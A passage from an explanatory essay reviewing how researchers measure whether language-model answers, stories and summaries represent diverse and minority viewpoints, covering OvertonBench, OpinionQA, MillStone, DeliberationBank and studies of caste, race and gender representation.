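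Leaving religion out seems right for some of the 150 questions, such as "How old is the universe?" People's expectations of a religious reference were relatively high for this question, and the models scored zero. GPT-5.4 replied that the universe is about 13.8 billion years old. Wingate and colleagues note that it could have acknowledged creation stories and young-earth creationism. Some readers might welcome a sentence about what different religions teach, but an answer that wrongly offered 6,000 years as a second estimate would also earn full marks.

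### Coverage needs a check on validity

If the judge only checks for matches, adding another view to an answer can raise its coverage score but never lower it. A chatbot could therefore get a perfect score by listing every opinion anyone has posted on the subject. The score would not penalize it for including unreasonable views, even though the Overton standard allows only reasonable ones.

A second measure, validity, is the share of an answer's views that are reasonable. Let A be the set of views in an answer and W the set of reasonable views on the question. Then

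coverage = |A ∩ W| / |W|

validity = |A ∩ W| / |A|

where |A ∩ W| is the number of reasonable views in the answer. Take the three views about the father's feeding tube. A chatbot that explains all three and adds that hospitals withdraw food to harvest organs has a coverage of 3/3 and a validity of 3/4. One that recommends stopping and mentions nothing else has a coverage of 1/3 and a validity of 1/1. Either score alone would make one of these bad answers look perfect.

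PluralEval includes both measures, under the names recall and precision. But its W contains whatever people wrote on Reddit, so a popular falsehood counts as valid and a reasonable view that no commenter raised counts as invalid. OvertonBench has no measure of validity and counts every participant group's view as reasonable. To use the formulas properly, a researcher has to decide which views are reasonable by some other means, such as checking factual claims against evidence.

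The problem is most serious in medicine. In *Vital*, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 on 1,649 situations, most of them related to health. Each situation has a list of about seven relevant values. For "Abstain from vaccination", for example, the list includes health, autonomy and a duty to protect others. A separate model checked whether each sentence of an answer expressed any of the listed values.

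The models covered an average of 26.1 per cent of the values, and 30.5 per cent when the prompt asked for a range of perspectives. Versions of the same models without alignment training, which includes preference training, covered 17.2 per cent. Alignment training therefore seems to have broadened single answers, though it may have affected variety across repeated answers differently.

However, a value is only part of a viewpoint, so an answer can mention autonomy without giving any of the reasons people have for refusing a vaccine. Longer answers also tended to score higher, since each extra sentence is another chance to match a value. Google's Gemma averaged 17 sentences and covered 38.6 per cent of the values, while a Llama 2 model of similar size averaged 11 sentences and covered 20.8 per cent.

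One of the situations is "donating a kidney when i have only one". Shetty and colleagues compare two answers to it and find that both leave out perspectives. An answer should first make clear that the donor would have no kidney left, and only then discuss culture or personal choice. This matters more than the missing perspectives, but a coverage score cannot measure it.

### Models as judges

Most of these tests use a language model to judge whether an answer contains a view. When Mundada and colleagues compared their judge with two human annotators on 100 pairs of answers and opinions, it agreed with them 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, it was usually too lenient, accepting an opinion that was on the same topic as the answer but made a slightly different point.

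*PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on passages that mixed several opinions on controversial topics and found related errors. The models tended to overestimate the number of distinct views, and they misread concessions, where a writer grants a point before arguing against it. A judge with these weaknesses could count a view as covered when the answer mentions it only to dismiss it.

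Poole-Dayan and colleagues built an automatic version of OvertonBench in which Gemini 2.5 Pro predicts each participant's rating of an answer from their written view and some of their ratings of other answers. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale. This was only slightly better than averaging the same person's ratings of the other seven answers, which gave an error of 0.70.

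They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the judge's and the participants' rankings of the models. In each comparison, though, they replaced the human ratings for only one model and kept them for the other seven, which makes a high correlation likely. If all eight models are ranked by the judge's scores, the correlation with the participants' ranking is only about 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accounts for much of the difference, because the participants ranked it seventh on the political questions and the judge ranked it first.

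The judge's errors matter for newer models because only the judge has scored them. In June 2026 the OvertonBench project's page still listed eight assessed models. The paper's appendix adds three more, scored only on the political questions. Grok-4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 scored 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188. The judge overrated Claude 3.7 Sonnet by about 0.10, so differences of that size between the newer models may only reflect judge error. Companies have since released much stronger models, and OvertonBench has no human ratings for them.

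### The wording of the judge's question

Someone who wants to stop the feeding tube might give a 3 to the invented chatbot that explains all three views, because two-thirds of its answer argues for something else. If people with the other two views did the same, no group's average would reach 4, and the answer would have a coverage of zero despite containing every view. This could partly explain why seven models scored zero on gun control.

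In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) similarly objected that the original wording favours answers that take one side. They instead told the judge to check whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches the participant's view, and not to penalise an answer just for including others. Under this wording, the three-view answer could have a coverage of 1.

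The original question measures whether people feel represented, which would suit a study of trust in chatbots. The altered one measures whether a reader would come across the view, which matters more to someone who is undecided. Scores from the two are not comparable, so GPT-5.4's 0.441 on the altered question is not evidence that it covers more than the older models, which averaged 0.39 on the original. Fu and colleagues also used a different judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and published no scores with the original wording, so the size of the effect of changing the wording is unknown.

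### Training a model for coverage

The simplest way to broaden an answer is to ask for several perspectives in the prompt. Modular Pluralism (Feng et al., 2024) instead uses smaller models, each trained on text from a different community or political leaning, to write comments on the question. A main model then combines these comments into one answer.

Fu and colleagues tried to train a single small model to give broad answers without being told to. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, software scores each one, and training makes the model more likely to produce those that score above average. An answer can earn up to 1.5 points for covering the views on a reference list, 0.3 for keeping its views distinct and 0.2 for following a set format.

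To score coverage, the software pairs each view in the answer with at most one view on the list. In one test, a model trained without this rule scored 39.4 instead of 54.6. Without the reward for distinct views, the model learned to write longer and longer answers to pick up more matches. Adding the reward made the length level off and left coverage about the same.

The table gives two kinds of score. The first is the average probability, in per cent, that an answer expresses the views on the reference list, as estimated by a separate model. The second is coverage on the OvertonBench questions with the altered wording.

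| Model | Reference views (%) | OvertonBench questions, altered wording |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted for several perspectives | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for coverage | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted for several perspectives | 39.2 | 0.441 |

After training, a small model overtook GPT-5.4 on the reference list and came close to it on the OvertonBench questions. The improvement was much smaller on OvertonBench, at 27 per cent compared with 73 per cent. A likely reason is that the reference list resembles the training data. A language model produced the list's views and people then checked them, whereas OvertonBench's views came from its participants. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their data may favour the values of majority groups.

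Modular Pluralism did better in the test by Fu and colleagues than in the health test by Shetty and colleagues, where it covered 20.1 per cent of the values, compared with 26.1 per cent for the same main models on their own. The smaller models' comments in the health test contained 47.8 per cent of the values, so more than half of that coverage was lost when the main model combined them. Some of the loss may come from the scoring, which handles sentences with several ideas poorly. Fu and colleagues used a newer main model and told it to give each perspective its own sentence, which may explain the better result.

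Higher coverage on these tests does not guarantee a better account of anyone's view. One of the trained models produced ten perspectives on playing video games when there is no work to do, including a right to leisure, a right to privacy and a duty to contribute to society. The answer reads like a list of headings, and few people would give privacy as their reason for playing. The OvertonBench participants could have judged whether they recognised their views in the trained models' answers, but they never rated those answers.

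## Measuring whose views appear across many answers

Suppose a chatbot writes a story about a wedding in India, and the couple is Hindu. About 14 per cent of Indians are Muslim, so a chatbot that chose religions in proportion to the population would leave Muslims out of most single stories. People who each ask for one story therefore have no reason to suspect a bias, even if none of them gets a Muslim couple. But if the chatbot chose in proportion for 100 stories, the chance of never choosing a Muslim couple would be about one in 3.5 million. Someone who read all 100 and found no Muslim couples could be confident that it was not choosing in proportion.

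Smaller groups require larger samples. If a group makes up 1 per cent of the population, a model that represented it proportionately would still leave it out of 37 per cent of 100-story samples. With 1,000 stories per sample, it would leave the group out of about one sample in 23,000. A researcher also needs something to compare the stories with, such as a census. Opinions are usually compared with a survey.

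### Comparing a model with a survey

The best-known early test of this kind is OpinionQA. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew polls of US adults to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They read each model's probabilities directly instead of collecting thousands of answers. If the choices are labelled A to D, the probability of each letter as the next token is the share of the time the model would choose that answer if asked many times. They compared these shares with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over.

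The choices usually run in order, for example from "A great deal" to "Not at all", so being one step out is less serious than being three steps out. The score takes this into account. Number the choices from 1 to N, and find the cheapest way to turn the model's distribution into the human one, where the cost is the share of answers moved multiplied by the number of steps. This cost is the 1-Wasserstein distance, W. Then

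alignment = the average over all questions of 1 − W / (N − 1).

The largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

The hundred people who considered the dying father's case split 70, 20 and 10 between "stop", "wait" and "continue", which are ordered from the least time on the tube to the most. To match a chatbot that always says "stop", 20 per cent of the people's answers have to move one step and 10 per cent two steps. So W = 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4, and the score is 1 − 0.4/2 = 0.8.

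| Chatbot's answers: stop / wait / continue (%) | Total variation distance | W | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 70 / 30 / 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 80 / 20 / 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.80 |

Unlike total variation distance, this score is lower when a chatbot replaces the religious families' answers with "stop" than when it replaces them with "wait". But the first two chatbots tie on both measures, although one of them never says "continue". A chatbot can also get a fairly high score, 0.8, while never voicing the views of 30 people in a hundred.

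Santurkar and colleagues found that, on most topics, the models differed from the US public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Training on human feedback tended to widen the gap. OpenAI's ada, which had no such training, scored between 0.79 and 0.82 for similarity to five groups ranging from very liberal to very conservative. The later text-davinci-003, which had this training, scored 0.72 for similarity to liberals and 0.66 for similarity to the very conservative.

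This was a shift to the left only in relative terms, because text-davinci-003 also matched liberals less well than ada did (0.721 compared with 0.798). This is probably because it put nearly all its probability on one answer. Its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99 per cent of the time, whereas real groups contain dissenters. A model can therefore lean towards a group and still under-represent the range of opinion inside it.

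All nine models poorly matched the views of some groups, including Mormons, widowed people and those aged 65 and over. Stanford HAI's *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), a policy brief on the same research, also lists people who regularly attend religious services. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually helped a little but did not remove these gaps.

OpenAI has since retired the models it supplied, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The multiple-choice format also has limits that apply to newer tests. People who ask a chatbot about gun control don't normally supply four options, and a letter records a position but not the reasons for it. Santurkar and colleagues call OpinionQA a probe and not a benchmark, because a model that matched the public perfectly would also match its racist views.

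### Whether a different chatbot would help

A user whose chatbot always takes the same side could try a different chatbot. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) provide some evidence on how often the second chatbot would take a different side. They took 107 contentious issues from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, reworded each one neutrally and told models to choose between two positions. Each model answered 90 times per issue, and five models completed the full set.

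On 26 issues, the share of answers on each side differed by less than ten percentage points between any two of the five models. Almost all the answers took the same side on 21 of these issues, including school book bans, employer vaccine mandates and whether golf is a sport. On another 12 issues, at least two models differed by more than 80 points. For example, only Claude Opus 4's answers strongly opposed school uniforms.

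For about a fifth of the issues, switching between these five models would almost never have produced the other position. Whether that matters depends on how many people hold that position. MillStone has no human answers for comparison, so the models could be leaving out one person in twenty or more than half the public.

The forced choice probably exaggerates how one-sided the models are in ordinary use, since a model that is free to write several paragraphs can describe both positions. Opus 4 often declined to choose, including in 83 per cent of its answers on gun control, though these refusals disappeared when the prompt included arguments, even balanced ones. Arguments also changed the models' positions. Llama 3.1 405B always gave a negative view of the Affordable Care Act when the prompt contained only arguments against the law, but did so 6.7 per cent of the time when the prompt included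 a single argument in favour. A chatbot that searches the web before answering may therefore take sides quite differently from the same model tested without documents.

### Simulated survey respondents

Some social scientists have proposed using language models in place of survey respondents. They describe a person to the model, ask it to answer as that person, and repeat this for each person in the sample. If this method worked, the simulated sample would contain minority views in the right proportions.

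In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, Li, Li and Qiu (2025) tested this with GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. ("Das Man" is the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" whose opinions people adopt without reflection.) The study used 395 descriptions, each a combination of sex, race, education and religion that occurs in a large 2020 survey of US voters. The models answered one question on when the law should permit abortion and another on what should happen to unauthorised immigrants.

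Li and colleagues then counted the subgroups in which more than 95 per cent of the answers were the same. On abortion, 40 per cent of the real subgroups and 80 per cent of GPT-4's were this uniform. On immigration, 30 per cent of the real subgroups and nearly all of GPT-4's were. The real figures are probably too high, because about 6,500 respondents were spread over 395 subgroups, an average of 16 in each, and a subgroup with one member is always unanimous. The models therefore probably exaggerate agreement by more than these figures indicate.

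The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave more varied answers and was slightly less accurate. This is less surprising given that the study defines accuracy as the chance that a random answer from the model matches the answer of a random member of the same subgroup. In the example of the hundred people and the feeding tube, a chatbot that copied their proportions exactly would match 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54 per cent of the time, while one that always said "stop" would match 70 per cent. On abortion, after weighting by subgroup size, a perfect copy of the survey would score 0.44, while GPT-4 scored 0.49. Choosing a model by this measure therefore favours models that leave out minority views.

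The answers also changed with the amount of detail in the description. When the description included sex, race and education, GPT-4's most common answer was that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion. When it also included religion, the most common answer across all the subgroups became that the law should allow abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. In the survey itself, about half the respondents chose the first answer and 23 per cent the second. This shift could not happen in a real survey, because dividing respondents into finer groups doesn't change their answers. One possible explanation is that mentioning a religion leads GPT-4 to give the opinion people associate with that religion, which under-represents believers who think otherwise.

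On immigration the totals were more stable, but only because the models gave nearly the same answer to everyone. All four models had a weighted accuracy of 0.55, which matches the 55 per cent of respondents who chose the most popular option, letting unauthorised immigrants qualify for citizenship if they meet certain requirements.

Li and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. To simulate what men think, a researcher can ask about many specific kinds of men and combine the answers according to how common each kind is. This produces more varied answers than asking about "a man", but it does not make the variety correct, as the shift on abortion shows.

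It may be simpler to ask a model for the proportions directly. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Meister and colleagues, which found that models are generally more accurate when they state a population's split of opinion than when they reproduce it over many answers. So a chatbot could report that a tenth of people would continue the tube and still almost never give that answer itself.

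### When the total is right and the groups are wrong

A chatbot can match a whole sample and still get a group within it wrong, as happened with the congregation in the feeding-tube example. The hypothetical case that Wu and Bodhwani describe is simpler and more extreme. Two groups of equal size answer a question with two options. In one group 80 per cent of people choose option A, and in the other 20 per cent do. A model reverses them:

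| | Humans choosing A | Model choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Group 2 | 20% | 80% |
| Whole population | 50% | 50% |

The total variation distance is zero for the population and 0.6 for each group. The model's OpinionQA score would be a perfect 1 for the population and 0.4 for each group.

Wu and Bodhwani present this as a mathematical possibility, not as something a model has done, but milder cases appear in real data. In 2024, Bisbee and colleagues compared simulated respondents with a US survey. According to Li and colleagues' summary, the simulated averages could be similar to those of the whole population, but the statistical relationships between people's characteristics and their opinions often differed, and some were reversed.

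### Who appears in stories

No survey records what opinions a short story should contain, so researchers who study stories usually count characters by identity. Like Tuchman's figures for television, these counts don't measure opinions, but they are evidence about which groups a model treats as the default. Generated text also has uses beyond entertainment, and Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, mention simulated interviews with asylum seekers.

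#### Caste and religion in India

In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. They chose these events because the rituals usually reveal a family's religion and often its caste. Half the prompts also asked for the caste of the main characters where it was relevant. The researchers then read the stories, recorded the religion or caste in each and compared the totals with the 2011 census.

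Indian governments list disadvantaged communities under three headings: Scheduled Castes (which include Dalits), Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes. Everyone else belongs to the General castes. When the model wrote each story afresh, General castes were over-represented in all four states. In birth stories from Uttar Pradesh, their share was 54 percentage points above their share of the population. The smallest gap for births was 34 points, in Odisha.

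Seth and colleagues also showed the model its earlier stories and asked for "another" story or "a different" one. In stories about births, asking for "another" reduced the share of General castes in every state. It fell below their share of the population in Rajasthan and Odisha, but they remained over-represented in Tamil Nadu and Uttar Pradesh. Asking for "a different" story brought Rajasthan close to its real proportions but left General castes over-represented again in Odisha. Even with these requests, General castes were 43 points above their population share in Uttar Pradesh. The requests made little difference to religion in three of the states, where Hindus continued to dominate. In Odisha, the requests brought in more tribal rituals but few Muslims.

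An improved count did not always mean a better portrayal. Many of the Odisha stories called their characters "tribal" without naming a tribe, and 18 per cent of the state's stories used a caste name that the researchers could not find anywhere. Weddings between people of different caste categories were far more common than in real life, occurring at about the rate expected if the model picked the bride's and groom's castes independently. Seth and colleagues suspect that the model was often swapping identity labels in a standard plot.

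The study covers one model, which newer ones have replaced, and all the prompts were in English. The census was also more than a decade old. Population shares change too slowly for its age to explain a gap of 54 points, but its age could matter where the stories came within a few points of the census.

#### Star students and struggling students

*Laissez-Faire Harms*, by Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (latest version October 2025), analyzes 500,000 short texts that five models from 2023 wrote about Americans at school, at work and in personal relationships. The prompts never specified anyone's race, gender or sexuality. The study distinguishes three harms: omission, when a group seldom appears; subordination, when its members appear mostly in weaker roles; and stereotyping.

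The measure of omission is the representation ratio:

representation ratio = the group's share of characters / the group's share of the population.

A group that makes up 3 per cent of the characters and 12 per cent of the population has a ratio of 0.25. The longer 2024 version by Shieh and colleagues gives the median ratios across the five models for stories in which no character has power over another. Among racial minorities, the lowest ratio was 0.22, for Middle Eastern and North African characters in stories about work, and the highest was 0.66, for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. White characters had ratios between 1.25 and 1.34, depending on the setting. Characters with non-binary pronouns had a ratio of 0.10, and more than 97 per cent of the romantic couples were a man and a woman.

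The figures for white characters look mild beside the others, partly because their ratio has a low maximum. White people are about 59 per cent of the US population, so the ratio could not exceed 1.69 even if every character were white. A ratio of 1.34 means that roughly four in five characters are white.

Other prompts asked for stories in which one character has more power than another, such as a star student who helps a struggling one. Minority characters appeared much more often in these stories, but mainly as the person who needed help. In the 2025 version, Shieh and colleagues report that in Claude's stories, "Juan" was the struggling student 1,380 times and the star once. Across all five models, "Maria" was the struggling student 13,580 times and the star 364 times. In one story, John tutors Maria, who has just moved from Mexico, in Spanish. A researcher who counted only how many Latino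 characters appeared would have seen a large improvement over the first set of prompts.

The subordination ratio detects this by dividing a group's share of the weaker roles by its share of the stronger ones. A value above 1 means the group appears disproportionately in the weaker role. The median for white female characters in the school stories was 0.25.

In this study, the researchers inferred each character's race from the character's first name, using Florida voter records in which people state their own race. About 75 per cent of voters called Sarah are white, so each Sarah counts as three-quarters of a white character, and the remaining quarter is divided among other groups. This is reasonable on average, but it assumes that the models give names to people of each race roughly as American parents do. If a model wrote about a Black scientist called Sarah, she would still be counted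 as three-quarters white. The method is weakest for Native Americans, whose first names are often the same as everyone else's, so the researchers also searched the stories for explicit terms such as "Native American" and found few.

#### Animals without a gender

The five models are all obsolete, and newer ones may omit people in a different way. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six recent models complete stories about talking animals whose gender the prompt did not specify. According to the University of Washington (2026), GPT-5.1 made the animal male in 65 per cent of its responses and Gemini in 63 per cent. Olmo, an open model, did so in only 12 per cent, but 85 per cent of its animals had no gender because it wrote "it" or repeated a noun such as "the bird". Claude had the highest share of female animals, at 4 per cent.

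A developer who measured only the share of male characters would rank Olmo as the fairest of the six models, even though it also wrote hardly any female characters. The models used "they" for a single animal only twice in the whole study, whereas human writers in another study did so in about 3 per cent of responses.

### Reviews and fan fiction

Two studies from 2026 measure variety in the writing itself, without a preset list of opinions or identities to count. Both start from a large collection of human texts and test how much of its range a model reproduces over many attempts. This differs from measuring the coverage of a single answer, because a view counts as covered even if it appears in only one of a hundred generated texts.

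*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) used reader reviews of 100 books from Goodreads. Software grouped similar sentences into topics, such as complaints about how long an author takes to write a book. It then grouped whole reviews by their mix of topics, and each group counted as a perspective. Five models wrote 100 reviews of every book.

The generated reviews covered between 41 and 98 per cent of the topics, depending on the model and the prompt, but only between 28.5 and 51.6 per cent of the perspectives. A separate set of human reviews covered 97.6 per cent of the perspectives. The gap between topic and perspective coverage was widest for Gemini 2.5 when each prompt described a different reviewer. Its reviews mentioned nearly every topic but combined them in far fewer ways than readers do, so they covered only a third of the perspectives.

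Human readers gave the books an average of 3.5 stars out of five, with a standard deviation of 1.3. GPT-4.1 gave them an average of 4.1 stars, with a standard deviation of about 0.6, so it wrote almost no harsh reviews. When it was given a description of a different reviewer each time, its average fell to 3.5, the same as the readers', but its standard deviation rose only to 0.7. People who loved or hated a book were still under-represented, which a comparison of averages would not show.

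This study defines a perspective as a mix of topics, which is looser than a position with its reasons. Two readers who discuss the plot and the ending in similar amounts may disagree completely about both. The researchers also chose to use five perspectives per book, and the percentages would change with a different number.

Yang and colleagues used a similar method on Harry Potter fan fiction. They converted passages of 200 to 250 words into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar content, and counted a human passage as covered if at least one generated story lay near it. On average, five open models covered 46.7 per cent of the human passages, while an equally large sample of other human passages covered 88.5 per cent. Raising the temperature, which makes a model more likely to choose less probable words, increased the models' average from 39.9 to 53.4 per cent.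 When stories from several models were pooled, each added model increased coverage by less than the one before, and the combined pool never reached the human level.

The models fell furthest behind human writers on unusual passages, the ones with few others near them, which human writers also cover less well. The passages the best-performing model covered were more likely to feature familiar characters and places, while the ones it missed more often included characters from outside the Harry Potter books. Romances between a man and a woman were 6 percentage points more common among the covered passages. Romances between two men were 3 points less common, though that difference could be due to chance.

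Closeness is a lenient test of whether two passages match. When two people and two language models judged pairs that counted as a match, they found the events clearly similar in only 32 per cent of them. The share of human stories with a real counterpart would therefore be lower than 46.7 per cent, though a stricter test would also lower the human benchmark. The comparison is also a little unfair to the models, which had to write a complete story in 250 words, while the human passages came from a fan site where nobody had set that task. This difference may explain some of the fragmentary writing that the models missed.

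## Minority opinions in summaries of public debate

Summaries are easier to check than other answers, because the model is given the opinions that its summary should reflect. Suppose a hospital asks the public about cases like the dying father's, gets the hundred opinions from the earlier example, and has a chatbot summarise them as "Most people put comfort first, though some would wait a few weeks." Anyone who has the opinions can see that ten people gave a religious reason for continuing and that the summary doesn't mention them.

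Decision-makers may read only the summary of a public debate. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, want models to condense thousands of contributions to such debates, which now takes teams of trained facilitators. They also warn that these summaries often under-represent minority views, and the studies they cite include one that Pei and Pentland co-wrote.

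### DeliberationBank

That study is *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, which Zhu, Yang and colleagues published in 2025 and revised in 2026. They put each of ten questions to 300 people in the United States. Five were yes-or-no questions about policy, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five were open, such as "How has AI changed your life?" The 3,000 opinions are the first part of a dataset called DeliberationBank.

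Five models then wrote 750 summaries of samples of these opinions, and six new people judged each summary, for a total of 4,500 judgements. Each person first wrote down their own opinion. They then rated from 1 to 5 how well the summary reflected their perspective (its representativeness), how informative and how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary.

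Zhu and colleagues used most of these judgements to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how people would rate a summary. It takes one person's opinion and a summary, and scores the summary between 0 and 1 on each of the four criteria. This makes it practical to score a summary against every opinion that went into it. The researchers used DeliberationJudge to compare 18 models, whose overall scores ranged from 0.550 for the smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, to 0.622 for GPT-5-mini. Scores rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off.

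### Feeling unusual and being unusual

To find out how minority opinions fared, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would be good or bad for the country, and how AI had changed people's lives. They defined "minority" in two ways.

The first was self-report, in which participants said whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the US. Those who answered "yes" counted as the minority, and those who answered "no" or "I'm not sure" did not.

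The second was rarity of wording and reasoning. Software converted each opinion into a list of 384 numbers, so that similar texts lay close together. It then compared how crowded the space was around each opinion and around its 20 nearest neighbours:

local outlier factor = average density around the neighbours / density around the opinion.

A value well above 1 means that an opinion stands apart from those closest to it, and the 10% of opinions with the highest values counted as the minority. For tariffs, the software made this selection separately among people who expected good effects, bad effects or neither. It therefore picked out unusual arguments even for the most popular position, and neither definition simply selects the smaller side of the debate.

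The table gives the gap in representativeness, which is the average score of the other opinions minus the average score of the minority opinions. The last column uses the original 300 opinions on each question.

| How the minority was chosen | Tariffs | AI in people's lives | All ten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 | – |
| Rarity | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.036 |
| At random, as a control | 0.001–0.002 | 0.001–0.002 | 0.001 |

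The 0.08 gap is the largest for any model, while the rarity figures are averages across models. On the ten questions, the gap by rarity ranged only from 0.031 to 0.040 across the 18 models, so choosing a different model would have made little difference.

The overlap of less than 10 per cent between these two minorities is a Jaccard similarity, which is the number of people in both groups divided by the number in at least one. It was 0.090 for tariffs and 0.096 for AI. Two unrelated groups that each contained a tenth of the participants would score about 0.05, so whether people felt they were in the minority had very little to do with whether their opinions were unusual. One person who felt in the minority was unsure about tariffs and wanted more data, as many other participants did. Another participant made the rare argument that tariffs are welcome because they restart conversations about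 race, but did not feel in the minority.

### How much the gaps matter

The judge's range from 0 to 1 corresponds to eight points of human rating, because its training put ratings and comparisons on a common scale from −1 to 7. A gap of 0.08 is therefore 0.64 of a point on the scale from 1 to 5, and the ten-question average of 0.036 is 0.29 of a point. The loss for people who felt in the minority on tariffs could be about as large as the 0.07 difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models, although the overall score averages all four criteria.

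Zhu and colleagues stress that the ten-question gap is 34 times as large as the gap for randomly chosen opinions. This ratio is good evidence that the difference in group size did not cause the ten-question gap. But it is a poor guide to how serious that gap is, because the gap for randomly chosen opinions is only 0.001, and even a small gap would be many times larger.

An average loss of 0.29 of a point could also arise because every minority opinion loses a little, or because about seven in a hundred fall from a rating of 5 to 1 while the rest lose nothing. Only the second would be omission, and counting the opinions missing from each summary would distinguish the two cases.

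Some gap may be appropriate. One of the rare opinions came from a person who uses AI to help brew kombucha, and a good summary of 1,000 opinions can leave that opinion out. The models' instructions also called only for an overall summary and did not mention minority views. On a proportional standard, rare opinions should get less space than common ones. *WARP* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions from collections of opinions, applies this standard in one of its tests. In that test, an answer counts as misleading if it gives a 10 per cent minority the same weight as a 70 per cent majority, but it should still mention the rare opinion.

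### Whether the judge marks down rare opinions

All these gaps are based on scores from DeliberationJudge, which agrees only moderately with people. Its representativeness scores had a rank correlation of 0.47 with human ratings, and 0.20 on two questions outside its training data. GPT-5 did worse on the original questions, at 0.37, even after seeing five examples.

The judge could score rare opinions wrongly in either direction. It has seen few opinions like them, so it might give one a low score because the wording differs from the summary's, even when the summary makes the same point, and this would exaggerate the gap. But when unsure, it may also score everything near the average, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. The random control does not detect either error, because a random selection consists mostly of ordinary opinions. The self-reported gap is less open to the first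 error, since participants placed themselves in that minority and many of them wrote much the same things as everyone else.

DeliberationBank already has the data for a direct test. The people who provided the 4,500 judgements also wrote down their own opinions, so researchers could pick out the rare opinions and check whether the judge scores them lower than the people who wrote them did. Zhu and colleagues do not report such a test, and until someone runs one, the direction of the gap seems more reliable than its size.

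### Speakers who vanish from parliamentary summaries

In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) tested five models on 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006. A debate summary has to report who said what, so it can go wrong by leaving a speaker out or by attributing to them something they never said.

Standard measures of summary quality often miss both failures. In an example from the study, John wants to spend more money on doughnuts, Paul calls this a waste, and Ringo would prefer pastries. A summary that left Ringo out scored 0.71 on a widely used measure, while an accurate summary in different words scored only 0.62. Cunningham and colleagues therefore had a separate model reconstruct what each speaker had said from the summary alone, and they compared the reconstructions with the actual speeches. Under this method, the accurate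 summary scored 0.56 and the one without Ringo scored 0.51. Three people checked the reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged them correct 96 per cent of the time.

When the models summarised a whole debate in one step, people who spoke in the middle tended to be under-represented. Two small open models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, left many of them out completely. The two Claude models favoured early speakers, and GPT-5 represented speakers most evenly. Telling the models to give everyone equal attention had no significant effect on this bias.

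A more structured method reduced the effect of speaking order for every model. The model first summarised each speech separately, noting the issue, position, argument and proposal. It then combined all the positions, all the arguments and so on, and wrote the final summary from these. However, this sometimes lowered early speakers' scores. For Claude Sonnet 4, the study's regression implies that the score of a speaker in the middle rose from about 0.17 to 0.26, while the first speaker's fell from 0.46 to 0.38.

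DeliberationBank tested two models for a similar effect in lists of up to 1,000 opinions and found no consistent one. The difference between the tasks may explain this. An anonymous opinion can survive in a summary because somebody else expressed it too, whereas a member of parliament is represented only if named. If six speakers oppose a tax for the same reason and the summary names one of them, it omits five speakers but no viewpoint. The parliamentary results are therefore stronger evidence about whose contributions summaries include than about which views they include.

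Two other biases remained under the structured method. Speakers of languages with less text online scored lower than English speakers, even when the models used the Parliament's official English translations. Some of this gap may come from the measurement. Cunningham and colleagues compared each reconstruction with the speech in its original language, and they note that both the translations and the comparison software may be less reliable for smaller languages.

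The other bias favoured left-of-centre parties. The Claude models covered these parties' speeches more fully, and so did Phi-4 once the structured method had stopped it from ignoring so many speakers. The bias came mainly from omission, as the summaries left out more of what speakers from other parties said. It did not disadvantage only small parties, since the largest group in the Parliament was the centre-right European People's Party.

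Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, separate the steps further. They tested their method on film reviews, where critics often disagree about the same script or performance. Software records whether each critic liked each aspect of the film, then calculates the overall verdict that differs least, in total, from the critics' opinions. A language model only puts this verdict into words. Summary quality depended much less on the choice of model than when the model also had to weigh the reviews, though GPT-5 did both jobs reasonably well.

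A steadier summary can still leave out minority views. Suppose seven critics like a script and three do not. A method that picks the verdict with the fewest disagreements will choose "good", because that conflicts with three critics rather than seven, and the summary will omit the three critics' view. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) instead uses rules from voting theory to select a set of participants' own statements, without rewriting them.

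### Letting people object to the summary

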